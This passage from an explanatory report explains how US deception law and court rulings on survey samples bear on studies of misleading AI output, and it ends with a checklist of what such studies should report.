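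Clinics can prevent much of this by giving each eligible patient a link that works once. When researchers also advertise openly, they can use a separate link for each source, then report the results with and without the people they could not verify.

### How the law treats the wrong audience

American regulators and courts have long faced the same problem, because whether an advertisement deceives depends on who sees it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the Commission considers how it would affect a reasonable member of that group. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, while doctors can use their training to judge an advertisement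 for a prescription drug. Results from a panel drawn from the general public could understate how much the first advertisement deceives terminally ill people and overstate how much the second deceives doctors.

Under the Commission's test, an advertisement could be deceptive even if its average effect were zero. If reasonable consumers interpret an advertisement in two ways and one interpretation is false, the seller is liable for that interpretation. But a baker is not liable just because a few people think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

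In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems (Inside Privacy, *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*, 2026). Under the proposal, a company that deliberately steers a system's outputs away from what users reasonably expect may be deceiving them, but inaccurate outputs alone would not break the law (the law firm Steptoe, *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*).

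Companies that sue over false advertising often commission surveys, and their opponents often object to who was surveyed. Diamond and colleagues describe a case about software that police departments use to manage digital evidence. The expert surveyed people who used photographs in law enforcement but had no say in buying such software, and the court excluded the survey. In another case, the court held that an advertisement aimed at people in the television trade should be tested on them, not on ordinary viewers.

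Diamond and colleagues distinguish samples that leave out part of the relevant population from samples that include outsiders. Omissions are usually worse, because researchers can often identify and remove outsiders but can't tell from the survey how the missing people would have answered. For instance, people at a running event probably know more about running shoes than other buyers do, so surveying only them would exaggerate how well buyers recognise a design.

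A few respondents from outside the target group may hardly affect a survey's result. *materiality survey is in* (2025) reports on a lawsuit against the clothing company Under Armour in which the court admitted a survey of 600 people even though 20 worked in the industry. If the effect on those 20 had been 25 points smaller than on everyone else, and they had been split evenly between the two conditions, they would have changed the overall result by less than one point.

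The ruling in *Quidel Corporation v. Siemens Medical Solutions USA, Inc.* (2019) concerned a deception experiment on endocrinologists. Quidel and Siemens both sold blood tests for Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, and Quidel accused Siemens of falsely advertising that its test detected only one type of antibody. Quidel's expert showed the endocrinologists either an excerpt from the Siemens website or an edited version. The expert counted 81.87% of the first group and 14.45% of the second as having received a false message, a difference of about 67 percentage points.

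Siemens objected that laboratories, not physicians, buy the tests. The court admitted the survey because there was evidence that some physicians influence which test a laboratory runs, but it said the findings would apply only to physicians' reactions. Siemens also argued that 17 unclear answers in the control group should count as misled, which would have raised the control figure to almost 25% and reduced the effect to about 57 points. The court left that dispute to the jury. It also noted that courts in its region admit surveys readily, so its decision does not mean the survey was a good one.

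Hospital managers read a chatbot developer's brochure before buying the system, and patients read the chatbot's answers. A test of whether the brochure misleads therefore needs managers, while a test of the answers needs patients.

Courts don't require random samples for experiments of this kind. Diamond and colleagues say that volunteers are generally acceptable if the researchers recruit relevant people and assign them to conditions at random. But they expect the expert to identify any trait that might change the effect and show that the sample accounts for it. Few AI studies that use crowdworkers in place of patients or professionals would meet that standard.

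### What a study should report

Diamond and colleagues list what a survey report should contain if a court is to rely on it. Most of the list also applies to studies of misleading output, though some items need to be added for AI. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, want every survey that uses AI to disclose what the AI did, how many respondents were human, and how people checked the AI's work. Their proposals mainly concern researchers' use of AI, so a study of misleading output should also report how the researchers handled participants' use of it.

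| What to report | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The target users, and whether the claim about them concerns the existence, direction, ranking or size of an effect | Whether the panel is relevant to the claim |
| The platform, dates, eligibility rules, pay and time limits | Who took part and how much reason they had to check |
| The exact outputs, control material and questions | Whether they could repeat the study with target users |
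| The number of people who started, dropped out and were excluded in each condition, with the reasons and the excluded people's data | Whether exclusions changed the result |
| Acceptance or belief in each condition, as well as the difference | Whether people already believed the claim |
| The effect at different levels of prior knowledge, trust in AI and other likely moderators | How the result might change with a different mix of people |
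| Earlier participation in similar studies | Whether practice or suspicion affected the answers |
| The rules on using AI, how the researchers enforced them, and the number of human participants | Whether the answers reflect what people believed |
| How the researchers verified that target users qualified | Whether impostors could have affected the comparison |
| The difference between the panel and the target sample, its confidence interval, and any equivalence limit chosen in advance | How closely the two groups agree |

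Verifying participants is especially important in health research. BMJ Group's *Safeguards are needed to protect evidence-based practice* (2025) advises clinicians and policymakers to be cautious about studies that recruited participants online and do not mention preventing impostors.

If a study has no sample of its target users, its main conclusion should name the group it tested, for example "the output raised acceptance of the false claim by 25 points among British crowdworkers". If the researchers expect patients to respond similarly, they can add this as a prediction and name the differences most likely to make it wrong, such as what patients have already learned from their doctors.
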